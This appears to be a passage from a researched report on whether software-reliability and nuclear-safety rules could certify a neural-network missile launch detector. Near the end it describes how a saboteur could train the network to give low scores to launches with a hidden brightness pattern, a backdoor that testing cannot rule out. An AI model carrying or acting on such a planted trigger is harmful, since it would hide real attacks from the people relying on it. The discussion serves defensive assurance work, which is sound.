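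Missed launches are difficult to test for because the launches available for testing are probably unlike an attack. Satellites record real launches when countries test missiles or send rockets into space. If the detector recognized 500 of these without a miss, the developer could claim a failure probability below 0.006 for similar launches, which is within SIL 2. But tests usually involve one missile at a time, from a small number of well-known sites. An attack could involve hundreds of missiles rising together from fields where nobody conducts tests, in whatever weather the attacker chose, and perhaps with an effort to deceive the sensors. Nobody has a recording of such an attack, and simulations can fill the gap only to the extent that their developers know what an attack would look like to the sensors.

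Some misses would also go unnoticed. If the people or programs that labelled the recorded tracks overlooked a launch, a detector that also overlooks it will be scored as correct.

The guide does describe a way to test without assumptions about operating conditions, which is to spread the test cases evenly across the full range of possible inputs. Its example is a shutdown function that depends on two measurements. Checking the function's thresholds to within 1% of each measurement's range takes 100 × 100, or 10,000 tests. Each additional measurement multiplies that number by 100. A track of ten scans, each with a brightness and two coordinates, contains 30 measurements and would need 10<sup>60</sup> tests.

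### The argument that testing cannot get there

The best-known statement of the problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center. It covers software whose failure could kill people, such as flight controls. Aviation's usual target for a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. By the rule above, demonstrating that rate requires about 340,000 years of failure-free testing.

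Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which predict how reliable the finished program will be from its record of failures during development. Developers fix the program after each failure, and the next failure usually takes longer to appear. Butler and Finelli concluded that these models would still require excessive testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each version failed once in 10,000 hours, and they failed independently, two would rarely fail together. But independence is an assumption, and showing that it holds at such low failure rates would take as much testing as before.

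Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. They found that if a program has run for some period without failing, and an observer has no other evidence about it, the observer should give it only an even chance of running for another period of the same length without failing. A warning crew whose new detector had run for a year without a false alarm could, on that evidence alone, be only 50% confident of another year without one. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later described the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify claiming as "relatively modest".

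These arguments are strongest against extreme targets. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. He therefore expects standards not to make it an explicit objective, and warns that developers who merely follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk. This seems right for the example detector. Although replaying twenty years of tracks could not prove SIL 2 for false alarms, it could easily reveal that a detector raises an alert every equinox.

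### Adding evidence from before the test

Littlewood and Strigini's even chance applies to an observer with no other evidence, but assessors usually have some. They may have reviewed the design or know how the team's earlier products performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior evidence with test results, but the answer depends on how the assessor turns an opinion into a probability distribution, and few people can defend every detail of their distribution.

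Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood and other researchers in London developed later, requires much less. The assessor states only one or two defensible beliefs, and the method fills in the rest in the most pessimistic way consistent with them. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any testing, that a program has no faults that could make it fail, but has no view on how bad it is otherwise. The most pessimistic assumption is then that the program, if faulty, has a failure probability of about 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, because such a fault is serious but still has a fair chance of escaping the tests. After *n* successes, the expected probability of failure on the next demand is at most about 0.04/*n*, so it takes about 400 successes to bring this down to 1 in 10,000. An assessor who started out treating every failure probability as equally likely would need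 about 10,000 successes.

(These are expected probabilities, so they do not compare directly with the 30,000 trials for a 95% confidence claim.)

The method saves a lot of testing for a small program that people have read, analysed and perhaps proved correct. It suits the learned detector much less well, because a detector of this kind almost certainly misjudges some tracks, so nobody could be 90% confident that it never does. The assessor could start from a weaker belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 20,000. For ordinary software, much of the support for such a belief comes from reading the code. For the detector, it would have to come from the quality of the training data or the record of earlier networks trained in the same way, and the assessor was already trying to work out how much confidence that kind of evidence justifies.

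### Proven in use

IEC 61508 also lets developers argue from a product's operating history, an approach known as "proven in use". The guide reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards gives an example in which a program has run at least 7.5 million times at several installations over several years. The assessor estimates that only one run in a hundred meets the statistical conditions, which leaves 75,000, and that 4,000 test runs would be enough to check every property of the program once. If each of the 75,000 runs checked one property at random, the chance that they missed at least one property would be about 3 in 100,000.

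The calculation requires an estimate of how many properties the program has, in this case about 4,000. For a hand-written program, that could be a count of the distinct cases it handles, but the detector has no comparable list of cases to count.

Operating history can still provide evidence about false alarms. The developer could run the detector alongside the existing system for years, without showing its alerts to the crew, and count its false alarms. Demonstrating SIL 1 this way would take 34 years without a false alarm, and much longer if the assessor discounted the history as heavily as in the guide's example. The history would provide almost no evidence about missed attacks, because a warning system can operate for decades without an attack occurring.

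The third edition of the guide has new wording, explanations and examples in its annex on "proven in use" (IEC, 2026). Whether a learned detector could qualify as proven in use would depend largely on how assessors treat retraining. The developer would have good reasons to retrain the detector every few years, as new missiles and satellites appeared, and each new set of weights would be a product with no operating history.

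## What do nuclear power regulators demand of protection software?

A reactor protection system is probably the closest civilian counterpart to a missile warning system. Both have to recognize a rare and dangerous event quickly and should ignore harmless events that resemble it. In a reactor, sensors measure quantities such as pressure, temperature and the number of neutrons in the core. When a reading crosses a set limit, the system trips the reactor by dropping control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction.

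A common design has four separate channels and trips the reactor when any two of them signal a trip. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency, and the channels fail independently. The system misses the emergency only if at least three channels miss it, which has a probability of about 4 × 0.01<sup>3</sup>, or 4 in a million. If each channel also has a 1% chance of signaling a trip when there is no emergency, the chance that two or more do so together is about 6 × 0.01<sup>2</sup>, or 6 in 10,000. Voting therefore reduces both misses and false alarms, which moving a detector's threshold cannot do.

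These figures assume that the channels fail independently. If just 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects all four channels, the system misses about one emergency in 10,000, and nearly all of those misses come from the shared cause. Running the same program on all four channels is an obvious shared cause. Four copies of the example detector would give the same score to the same sunlit cloud, so they would all vote the same way.

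### The American rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses several documents to review protection software. IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, centres on the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to still do its job after any one component fails. IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for the computers in such systems. Regulatory Guide 1.152 covers communication between channels and access to the equipment, so that a fault or an intruder in one place can't easily affect the rest. The example detector could probably meet many of these requirements, because its developer could run it on separate computers and control who has access to them.

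The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) is harder for the detector to satisfy. It explains how the agency's reviewers should assess common-cause failures that arise from hidden design defects. It is based on the premise that all but fairly simple digital systems are too complex to test fully, and that nobody can know all the ways they might fail. Reviewers therefore look for anything that redundant channels share, such as requirements, software or unnoticed connections. The NRC believes traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely common-cause failures are, so much of the review concerns what would happen to the plant if one occurred.

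Under a policy the NRC's commissioners revised in 2023, an applicant can show that its design reasonably prevents the failure, that something else at the plant would limit the harm, or that the failure adds little risk. Otherwise, it must provide a diverse means of protection, which the same flaw is unlikely to disable. This can be a different automatic system, or an operator who presses a button if there is enough time. The control room normally also needs displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system.

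The item about identical requirements is hard to apply to neural networks. Two networks with different designs might still fail on the same inputs if their developers trained them on the same recordings. Training data serve partly as a specification, so a reviewer could reasonably treat shared data as shared requirements.

### The British approach

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks for two kinds of evidence, which it calls legs. The first, production excellence, shows that the supplier specified, built and tested the system well. The second is independent confidence building, in which people independent of the supplier examine the finished product, preferably with different methods. EDF Energy (2024), which runs nuclear power stations in Britain, lists code analysis, black-box testing, maintenance records and prior use among the options for the second leg.

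ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, also limits the reliability that an operator may claim. Without a robust justification, the operator should generally claim no better than about three failures in ten demands. With the best current techniques, the limit for a single computer-based system is one failure in 10,000 demands. That would be the strongest claim in the SIL 3 band of IEC 61508, but ONR expects the developer to support it with methods from the next level up, SIL 4.

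ONR highly recommends statistical testing as part of the evidence. Showing with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 independent, realistic tests without a failure. ONR restricts this method to systems that act on demand, which would exclude the detector's continuous job of dismissing harmless tracks. The method could in principle test how often the detector misses launches, but the developer has no realistic attacks to test it on.

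Like regulators in other countries, ONR judges software reliability mainly on qualitative evidence and uses numerical results as support. A strong leg can reduce what the other leg needs, but both must be sound, so more testing could not make up for weak evidence about the design. Production excellence starts from an unambiguous and complete specification, which the detector does not have. For the most critical systems, ONR also expects the machine code to be translated back into a form that can be compared with the specification. For the detector, this would produce a short loop of arithmetic and a million numbers.

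One of ONR's expectations would suit a learned detector well. If independent checks reveal a significant number of faults, the operator must correct them and also re-examine the production process for similar mistakes elsewhere. Suppose the checkers found that the detector mistook sunlit clouds for launches. The developer could add some cloud tracks to the training data and retrain the network, but an inspector who followed ONR's guide would also want to know why the data had lacked those tracks and what else was missing.

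### The back-up at Sizewell B

Britain put these ideas into practice at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast. In 1989, an MP asked whether it was wise to rely solely on computers for the reactor's safety. The government replied that a computer-based primary protection system would guard against all faults, alongside a secondary system without computers (Hansard, 1989). Two years later, a minister said that the nuclear inspectorate would not allow the primary system's software to operate until Nuclear Electric, the plant's operator, had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

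Nuclear Electric extensively reviewed the software, which Westinghouse supplied. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, describes one part of the work. Static analysis means examining code without running it, and this analysis was retrospective because the code already existed. Ward also cites work by two Nuclear Electric engineers on showing that the memory chips' contents matched the source code. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, set out a programme of tests that ran a representative set of the hardware, using a test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates.

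The protection as a whole had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. ONR gives the typical split as one failure in 1,000 demands for the primary system and one in 10,000 for the secondary, which multiply to give the target. The computer-based primary system therefore had the weaker reliability claim, despite all the work on its software. *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reports that these figures were limited by the rates of common-cause failure that assessors assigned to each system, not by ordinary component failures.

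Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the systems fail independently. The argument at Sizewell B relied on the secondary system being simple hardware, which was unlikely to share a flaw with the computer. According to ONR, decades of research have not settled whether the same argument can be made for two complex computer systems. ONR allows for special cases, but it currently expects a simple hardware back-up where an operator needs fewer than one failure in 10,000 and a failure could release large amounts of radioactivity.

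More recent reviews follow a similar pattern. When ONR assessed the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, it found significant shortfalls in how the supplier had produced the FirmSys software platform. ONR accepted a programme of work to address them and judged the hardware-based secondary system different enough from the other layers of protection.

### The NRC's review of its own rules

In June 2023 the NRC began to assess whether its regulations were adequate for AI. The Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation, carried out the assessment, and the NRC published the report in October 2024. It covered more than 500 regulatory guides, which explain how to satisfy the regulations, and found potential gaps in 71 of them. The gaps fall into eight categories, which the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International has summarised.

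| Category | Why AI raises a question |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person does the task |
| Special computations | Guides say too little about how to evaluate a learned calculation |
| Testing before operation | Test programmes may leave out AI systems |
| Habitability | An autonomous plant might need to protect equipment rather than a crew |
| Periodic testing and monitoring | Guides assume that people do the checks |
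| Safety software | Existing guides are adequate but may need supplements |
| Radiation safety support | AI might do work now reserved for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | Operators' jobs, and when they take over, may change |

The verdict on safety software sounds encouraging for the detector, but flexible rules leave open whether a particular network could pass a review. The institute asked whether AI falls within each guide's scope, whether the guide is flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it adequately explains how to evaluate AI. A guide can be flexible because it specifies very little about the developer's method. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, calling the regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence".

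A learned model would clearly conflict with the regulations in a few places. They require physics-based models for calculations of emergency core cooling and fracture toughness, but mostly leave the method open elsewhere.

The institute's proposed supplements, which include guidance on data quality and on testing for rare events, address problems that the missile warning detector would also have. The institute also recommended fail-safe designs that detect when an input is very different from the training data, or when an output looks wrong, and stop the error from spreading. The input check might catch an unfamiliar glint off a cloud if the glint looks unusual in the measurements the detector receives, but it would miss a glint whose track closely resembles a launch.

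An NRC working group followed up in September 2025. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reported that the group had considered nine options and preferred five, all forms of guidance, ranging from an internal desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. Its least preferred options were writing new regulations, revising the old guides one by one, relying on consensus AI standards, and making no change. The group recommended a phased approach that lets each technical area choose the form of guidance that suits it and starts with the areas where AI will arrive first. Dennis also noted that, without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete.

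Later work has had little to do with protection software. In May 2026 the NRC invited bids for a study, worth up to $250,000, of the cybersecurity risks of AI in power plants, according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants*. The agency is also working with French and German organisations on software that analyses text, such as plant incident reports. In September 2026 the NRC still described its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, though it said some areas might need more guidance.

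There is little practical experience to draw on. Judging by Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, the uses of AI that companies presented at this NRC workshop were mostly in maintenance, planning the reactor core, managing waste and preparing documents.

### Principles from three regulators

The NRC, ONR and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) were more cautious in their joint paper of September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which they state is neither a requirement nor guidance. The paper sorts AI systems into four regions by how serious a failure would be and how autonomously the system operates. In region three, a failure could be serious, but people can verify the output before anyone acts on it. In region four, people may not be able to verify it in a reasonable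 time.

The example detector only shows its crew a score and an alert, so it nominally belongs in region three. But until a radar picks up the missile, several minutes after the satellites do, the crew can only re-examine the same infrared data. During those minutes, the detector is closer to region four, where the regulators say either the AI must work properly or something more robust must make up for its failure.

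They also state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. The first claim seems a little too strong for a frozen network, since tests on recorded tracks can bound its error rate on similar tracks, but it still holds for the probability of missing an attack.

CNSC, ONR and NRC instead rely on the rest of the system for reliability. They recommend using the simplest suitable technology, and suggest that conventional components could limit what the AI can do. For example, if a network adjusts the flow of cooling water, ordinary software could hold the flow within a range that engineers know to be safe. A wrong output from the network may then waste money but cannot overheat the core. The regulators also accept that some failures could be so serious that using AI would be very hard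 to justify.

### No safe output

Limiting the AI's output in this way works only if some range of outputs is safe. A reactor has such a range, at least roughly, because shutting it down usually makes it safer. Engineers can set the trip limit well below the point of danger and accept some unnecessary trips, since the main loss is electricity. They can also design a channel to signal a trip when it loses power.

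An unnecessary trip carries some risk. The NRC and ONR both require operators to consider whether spurious actions by protection systems could start an accident, and the three regulators warn against putting undue demand on safety systems. A reactor also still needs cooling after it shuts down. But these risks are manageable, the responses are well rehearsed, and the designer knows that, when in doubt, the system should trip the reactor.

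A missile warning system has no equivalent safe way to fail. If a channel that loses power reports a launch, a broken part can start an alert, much as a faulty circuit did at NORAD in June 1980. If the channel reports that all is well, it could hide an attack. Conventional software could not confine the detector to safe answers, because both "launch" and "no launch" can be catastrophically wrong.

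The closest equivalent to a safe state is probably to withhold the score. The detector could do this when it finds a fault in its own memory, or when a track is too unlike its training data, and leave the crew to judge the raw measurements. This would be better than a confident wrong answer, but it would not help when the detector gives a glint a high score of 0.97, and a detector that withholds its score provides no warning. A large attack might also look unlike anything in the training data, in which case the detector could mark hundreds of tracks as unfamiliar within a few minutes and leave the crew to judge them all.

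## Do the Pentagon's nuclear surety rules cover missile warning software?

The surety rules are the only one of the four bodies of rules that deals with nuclear weapons, so they look like the natural place to find requirements for missile warning software. Their purpose is to keep a nuclear weapon from exploding, or going anywhere, without a valid order. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a manual better known as DAFMAN 91-119, derives its requirements from four Department of Defense standards:

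1. A weapon that is in an accident, or that a crew jettisons, must not produce a nuclear yield, which the manual equates to four pounds of TNT.
2. Nobody may deliberately prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon except on emergency war orders or when competent authority directs it.
3. Nothing may inadvertently prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon, in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones.
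4. Weapons must have adequate security.

Each standard calls for "positive measures". In an older manual, the Department of Defense (1996) defined these as design features, safety rules, procedures, coded systems, physical security and other controls that make an accident or unauthorised act less likely or less harmful. It also defined "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not occur. The four standards contain no numbers, but some of the design criteria under them do. For example, if a weapon's high explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a yield above four pounds of TNT must be less than one in a million.

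A nuclear launch in response to a false alarm would not clearly breach any of these standards, because the president, who is a competent authority, would have ordered it deliberately. The launch would be inadvertent in the everyday sense that nobody meant to start a war over a false alarm. The 1996 manual describes a type of study called inadvertent launch analysis, which covers technical malfunctions, acts of God and human errors. Read on its own, that description could include a false warning. But the analysis is part of a programme for evaluating nuclear weapon systems, which the manual defines as a weapon, the means of delivering it, and the associated equipment, facilities, procedures and people.

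### Critical Signals and human intent

DAFMAN 91-119 turns the standards into software requirements. It applies to both the Air Force and the Space Force until the Space Force publishes its own version, so the detector would not be exempt from it just because the Space Force runs missile warning.

The manual is mostly about Critical Signals, which are actions or messages that intentionally help to ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe. A bomber crew, for example, might send one by entering a code that authorizes use of the weapon, another by consenting to prearm it, and a third by releasing it. Other Critical Signals arm the weapon, ignite the motor of a ground-launched missile, or confirm the target's location before the fuze can work. The Safing Command, which returns a weapon to a safe state, is also a Critical Signal.

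Every Critical Signal must originate in human intent, meaning an action by an authorised person. Designers should avoid a system that prearms a weapon unless somebody stops it. Before final launch or release, the software must receive two distinct human affirmations that the operator could not make by accident, while cancelling takes only one action. Software may send a Safing Command by itself when it detects a serious fault, because the manual treats the human intent behind safing as implicit.

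The programme office must trace each signal from the person who starts it to the mechanism that acts on it, and list every component in between. A component needs the closest scrutiny if it can read the signal or could alter it in a dangerous way. A converter that passes along an encrypted signal but cannot read or meaningfully change it does not count as having a safety impact.

These rules rely on the same kind of safe default as a reactor trip. The Department of the Air Force classes software's failure to pass on a launch signal as a reliability problem and generally not a safety problem, but failure to pass on a cancellation is a safety problem. The manual suggests adding a small device that deactivates all critical functions if it stops receiving regular "keep alive" messages from the main processor. The device can be simple enough to verify thoroughly, so the designer has to prove less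 about the complicated software it monitors.

Missile warning has no safe default of this kind. Under the surety rules' definition of safety, a false alarm would be dangerous and a missed launch would only make the system less reliable, but warning crews must treat both errors as dangerous.

### NSCCA, NSATE and regression testing

The Air Force Safety Center's nuclear weapons safety branch decides how much independent checking a piece of software needs, and can require three kinds of verification.

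| Verification | Typical software | What the checkers look for | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) | Software that starts, alters or validates a Critical Signal, or shares memory with software that does | Errors, unintended actions and deliberate sabotage | An independent organisation |
| Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) | Supporting software, such as navigation, the transfer of target data and some test equipment | Failures to meet the nuclear safety requirements | An independent organisation |
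| Nuclear Safety Regression Testing | Updates to other software that might affect Critical Signals indirectly | Side effects on certified software | The developer, or an organisation the programme office chooses |

For NSCCA and NSATE, the verifiers must be independent of the developer technically, managerially and financially. They cannot belong to the same company. If both are government teams, they can have no common boss below the head of a major command or agency. The developer may not bring a former verifier onto the same programme for at least three years, or longer if the last release of the software took longer. Each verifier signs a nondisclosure agreement. (The branch that judges the results is itself part of the Air Force.)

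The verifiers also keep their methods and test plans from the developer. When they report an error, they should not reveal which procedure found it. If an error looks like sabotage, they report it directly to the safety branch.

This secrecy would be particularly useful for testing a learned detector. A developer who knew which recorded tracks the verifiers planned to use could add them to the training data, perhaps without bad intent, and the detector would then score well on the test without being any better at recognizing launches. Machine learning developers try to avoid this by setting some data aside for testing, but they usually hold that data themselves. The surety rules would leave the test tracks with another organisation, whose staff could not join the development team for years.

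At the end of an NSCCA or NSATE, the verifiers should rebuild the program from its source code and compare their version with the delivered one, bit by bit, to show whether anyone had secretly added an instruction. This comparison would work for the code that runs the detector's network. Rebuilding the weights would mean retraining the network from the same data, which gives identical weights only if the developer has controlled every source of randomness in training. The verifiers could instead compare two copies of the weight file. That would prove the file had not changed since the developer delivered it, but it would not show whether anyone had tampered with the training.

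### Does paragraph 2.2 reach a warning system?

Paragraph 2.2 of the manual, which sets the manual's scope, does not mention missile warning. It covers software that handles data for targeting, prearming, arming, launching or releasing a nuclear weapon, for authorizing or monitoring its use, or for making it safe. It applies the same test to programmable chips, and also covers certain test equipment and the software for essential systems in weapons facilities. It includes software that only interfaces with any of these.

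The best textual argument for including the detector depends on the word "monitor", which almost certainly refers to checking the state of one's own weapon. An enemy missile with a nuclear warhead is arguably a nuclear weapon in use, and a missile warning system monitors it. But paragraph 2.2 is about "nuclear weapon system software", and it refers to the manual's chapter on Critical Signals for clarification. Those signals all go to the military's own weapons. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), an instruction last amended in March 2026, uses "monitor" similarly when it describes aircraft equipment that lets crews monitor and control nuclear weapons.

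The clause about interfacing software could apply if the warning system sent data electronically to launch software. The example detector doesn't, since it only outputs a score and an alert on a crew's display. Even if it did, the clause calls first for regression testing, the least demanding of the three kinds of verification.

If someone connected the alert directly to a launch mechanism, the detector would start a Critical Signal and would need an NSCCA. The arrangement would also violate the manual, because a person has to start a Critical Signal. The surety rules therefore prohibit warning software from launching a weapon on its own, but they do not certify the software.

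### The exemption for mission planning

The nearest comparison in the manual is aircraft mission planning software, which does not need nuclear safety design certification, even though targeting data counts as a Critical Signal and needs protection. The Department of the Air Force explains in a note that the operator "establishes human intent by entering targeting data into the nuclear weapon system".

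Suppose a fault in the planning software moves a target by 50 kilometres. The operator copies the wrong coordinates into the weapon system, which accepts them as entered. Certification treats the operator's action as the start of the signal, so whatever led the operator to enter those coordinates is outside its scope.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the detector. It shows a score to a crew, the crew reports to a command centre, and several more people discuss the report before the president hears of it. If having one person copy coordinates is enough to exempt the planning software, having several people who are supposed to question the warning should exempt the detector too.

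Drawing the line at the human decision makes good practical sense. A president might consider intelligence reports, phone calls and recent political events as well as sensor data, and no safety office could certify all of that. The line also leaves engineers with a system small enough to examine properly, because they can list every component that a Critical Signal passes through.

But the exemption assumes that the human action adds a check on the information. An operator who has planned a mission in advance may have time to compare the coordinates with a map. A warning crew may have only minutes and, at first, only the infrared data that the detector has already processed. If the crew trusts a score of 0.97 that is wrong, it passes the error on much as the operator passes on the wrong coordinates. The manual has detailed requirements for how software should respond to human intent, but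 none for the quality of the information behind that intent.

### Other surety rules

The certification instruction does not clearly bring warning software back into scope. It requires certification for the procedures, people, equipment, software, facilities and organisations that handle, maintain or operate nuclear weapons or nuclear weapon systems. Its glossary defines a nuclear weapon system as a combat delivery vehicle, its weapons, and the associated support equipment, facilities and services. Support equipment includes items such as tools and test sets, but not equipment that performs the mission. "Services" is vaguer, and someone could argue that early warning is a service to the missile force, but that reading would be odd because the rest of the definition describes the weapon and what moves, maintains or stores it.

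The certification process would also fit missile warning software poorly. A weapon system needs a design certification, which can include compatibility with the weapon, nuclear safety design, safety rules and technical orders. Its unit then needs an operational certification, which requires trained and vetted staff and a successful inspection. A warning squadron could train its staff and pass inspections, but the requirement for physical and electrical compatibility with a warhead would not apply to software in a satellite ground station.

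The companion manual on the design of nuclear weapon systems, which the Department of the Air Force (2023) amended by memorandum, limits design certification to weapon system designs or modifications that affect nuclear surety. In its section on command and control communications for ground-launched missiles, one amended requirement is that no single operator can transmit the authorization and launch command signal. This protects the transmission of launch orders to the missiles but does not address whether the warning that prompted an order was correct.

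The Department of the Air Force also has a general nuclear surety policy that covers nuclear weapons and weapon systems, nuclear power and propulsion systems, and reactors on the ground, among other things. Missile warning would have to count as part of a nuclear weapon system to be covered.

Warning software might fit better under the rules for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders to nuclear forces. The U.S. Air Force's instruction on these systems, *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2019), sets general direction and responsibilities. The surety requirements for software are in separate manuals. Some rules in this area are classified. For example, the Department of Defense's 1996 manual cites a directive on nuclear command and control whose number begins with an "S" for "secret".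 Classified requirements for warning software may well exist, but nothing in the public surety rules indicates that the detector would need an NSCCA or an NSATE.

### Applying the manual to the detector anyway

The Space Force could still choose to hold the detector to the manual's standards, but it would first have to decide which kind of verification to use. The treatment of navigation software offers a rough guide. Software that provides navigation data normally needs an NSATE, but it can avoid one if the weapon system combines at least two independent sources that rely on different phenomena, such as an inertial navigation system and a radar. The software that combines the sources would then most likely need an NSCCA. By analogy, if the missile warning system always confirmed an infrared detection by radar, the detector might need less scrutiny than the software that correlates the two.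 Until the radar data arrived, however, the crew would have only the detector's evidence.

The Department of the Air Force counts external parameters, configuration files and data files as software when they affect how a weapon system operates. A model's weight file would therefore count as software under the manual, even if the developer called it data. Under DO-178C, by contrast, engineers disagree about whether they can treat weights as parameter data and meet a statistical accuracy requirement.

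The table applies six of the manual's clauses to the frozen model and the code that runs it.

| Paragraph | Requirement | Code that runs the network | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4.3.1 | Source code, including code that a tool generated, should be intelligible and easy to audit | Passes, because it is a short loop | Fail in substance, because reviewers cannot interpret a million numbers |
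| 8.4 | Software must not be able to modify its own instructions or those of another application | Passes | Pass, because they do not change in service |
| 8.15.1 | No unused code, preferably shown by statement coverage | Passes with a single test track | Statement coverage cannot find weights that have no effect |
| 8.16.2 | No non-deterministic execution, if the software cancels Critical Signals or issues Safing Commands | Clause does not apply | Clause does not apply |
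| 9.2 | A mature, standardized language, specifically Ada, C or C++, and a program that is reproducible when compiled and run | Passes if the developer writes it in C, for example | Pass as a fixed file that the C program reads |
| 9.2.5 | The same static memory map each time the software runs | Passes if the network's size and location in memory are fixed | Pass, because they can always occupy the same four megabytes |

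So a frozen model could satisfy or fall outside every clause in the table except the one on intelligible source code, though a few of these results need qualification.

**Intelligible source code.** The developer could argue that this clause does not cover a separate weight file, because the file is software but not source code. The argument would be weaker if a tool had written the weights into a C program as constants, because the manual explicitly covers tool-generated source code. The clause uses "should", whereas the manual's formal requirements use "shall", so the safety branch might have some flexibility. A programme that cannot meet a requirement can also apply for a deviation. But the verifiers would still have to explain how they evaluated software whose most important part they could not read.

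**Self-modification.** A network that continued learning in service would change its weights. Arguing that weights are not "instructions" would do a developer little good, because a separate rule allows the programme office to field only certified configurations. The manual suggests a bit-for-bit comparison to prove that the fielded version is the certified one, and a detector that had learned from even one new track would no longer match.

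The manual calls statement coverage "a conclusive method" for proving that software contains no unused code. That works for hand-written code, but the network's program is so short that processing a single track runs every line. Some of the network's neurons might still output zero for every realistic track and so contribute nothing to the score. These neurons would be a kind of unused code that a statement coverage report would not reveal.

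The clause on non-deterministic execution prohibits algorithms that use random execution, as well as memory allocation and processor assignments that change while a program runs. It applies only to software that has to cancel a Critical Signal or make a weapon safe, and the detector does neither. However, the manual requires all developers to follow coding standards that mandate deterministic execution. A frozen network can meet such a standard, though getting fast processors to run it identically every time takes some engineering.

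Developers usually train networks in Python, but the detector could run the finished weights in service with a small C program. The manual does not require certification for compilers and test software, although it expects development tools to be mature and to come from a reputable source. As under DO-178C, the training program is more than an ordinary tool, because it produces the weights.

### Requirements that would help or hurt

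Several other requirements would make the detector safer because they deal well with random hardware failures. The manual requires memory that can correct any single-bit error and detect any double-bit error, which would protect the weights against a damaged memory cell. Software must also verify its files when it loads and assume that loading has failed until it receives confirmation of success.

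NORAD had a false alarm in June 1980 when a faulty circuit changed zeros to 2s in filler messages. In common computer codes, 0 and 2 differ by only one bit. The Department of the Air Force's rules on message formats require Critical Signals to use patterns that are not all zeros and that remain invalid after two bits have flipped. If NORAD's warning messages had followed a rule like this, the command posts' computers could have rejected many of the corrupted ones, provided the fault occurred after the step that added the protection. The Space Force could apply this requirement to warning messages without settling the questions about neural networks.

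Other requirements are harder to meet. Developers may not use open-source or commercial software unless the source code is available and they have fully reviewed it. Many neural networks run on large libraries of other people's code, so developers would probably have to write the detector's short program from scratch. They must also trace nuclear safety requirements through the design and implementation, usually down to individual functions. As with DO-178C, the trace would stop at the weight file.

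Regression testing would be difficult too. The manual bases the amount of retesting on which sections of the software have changed. If a programmer corrects one function in a conventional program, testers can concentrate on that function and whatever interacts with it. But retraining can slightly change all million weights, even if the developer only wanted to fix the detector's response to sunlit clouds, so testers would have no unchanged section to leave out.

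The 2022 amendment also prohibits continuous delivery of nuclear critical software, defined as software that can affect Critical Signals or block a Safing Command. In continuous delivery, a developer releases each update as soon as it passes a set of mostly automated tests. The Department of the Air Force objects that this would bypass the independent verifiers. Under the same rule, each retrained detector would have to wait for independent verification, and the crew might spend months using a model with a known weakness. Releasing the retrained model sooner could fix that weakness but introduce another that the tests missed.

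An NSCCA would raise the hardest problem, because its verifiers have to show that the software performs its authorised functions "and nothing else". They can search a hand-written program for instructions that have no legitimate purpose, but a saboteur could have trained the detector's network to give low scores to launches with one particular pattern of brightness. The network's weights would look normal, and so would its behaviour on every track without the pattern. Testers could find the sabotage if they tried the right pattern, but they could not show that no such pattern exists. The "nothing else" requirement is therefore stricter than a low average error rate, and a developer cannot meet it just by freezing the model.

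### The rewrite

The Air Force has begun to replace the manual. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 specialists from the Air Force, other government bodies and industry met for three days to rewrite it. A photo caption in Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) dates the session to June 2025, with publication expected later that year. In July 2026, however, the official online copy was still the 2020 text as amended in August 2022.

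Related documents can also be slow to reflect updates. The Department of the Air Force amended the certification instruction in March 2026, but the instruction still lists the 2012 edition of the software manual among its references.

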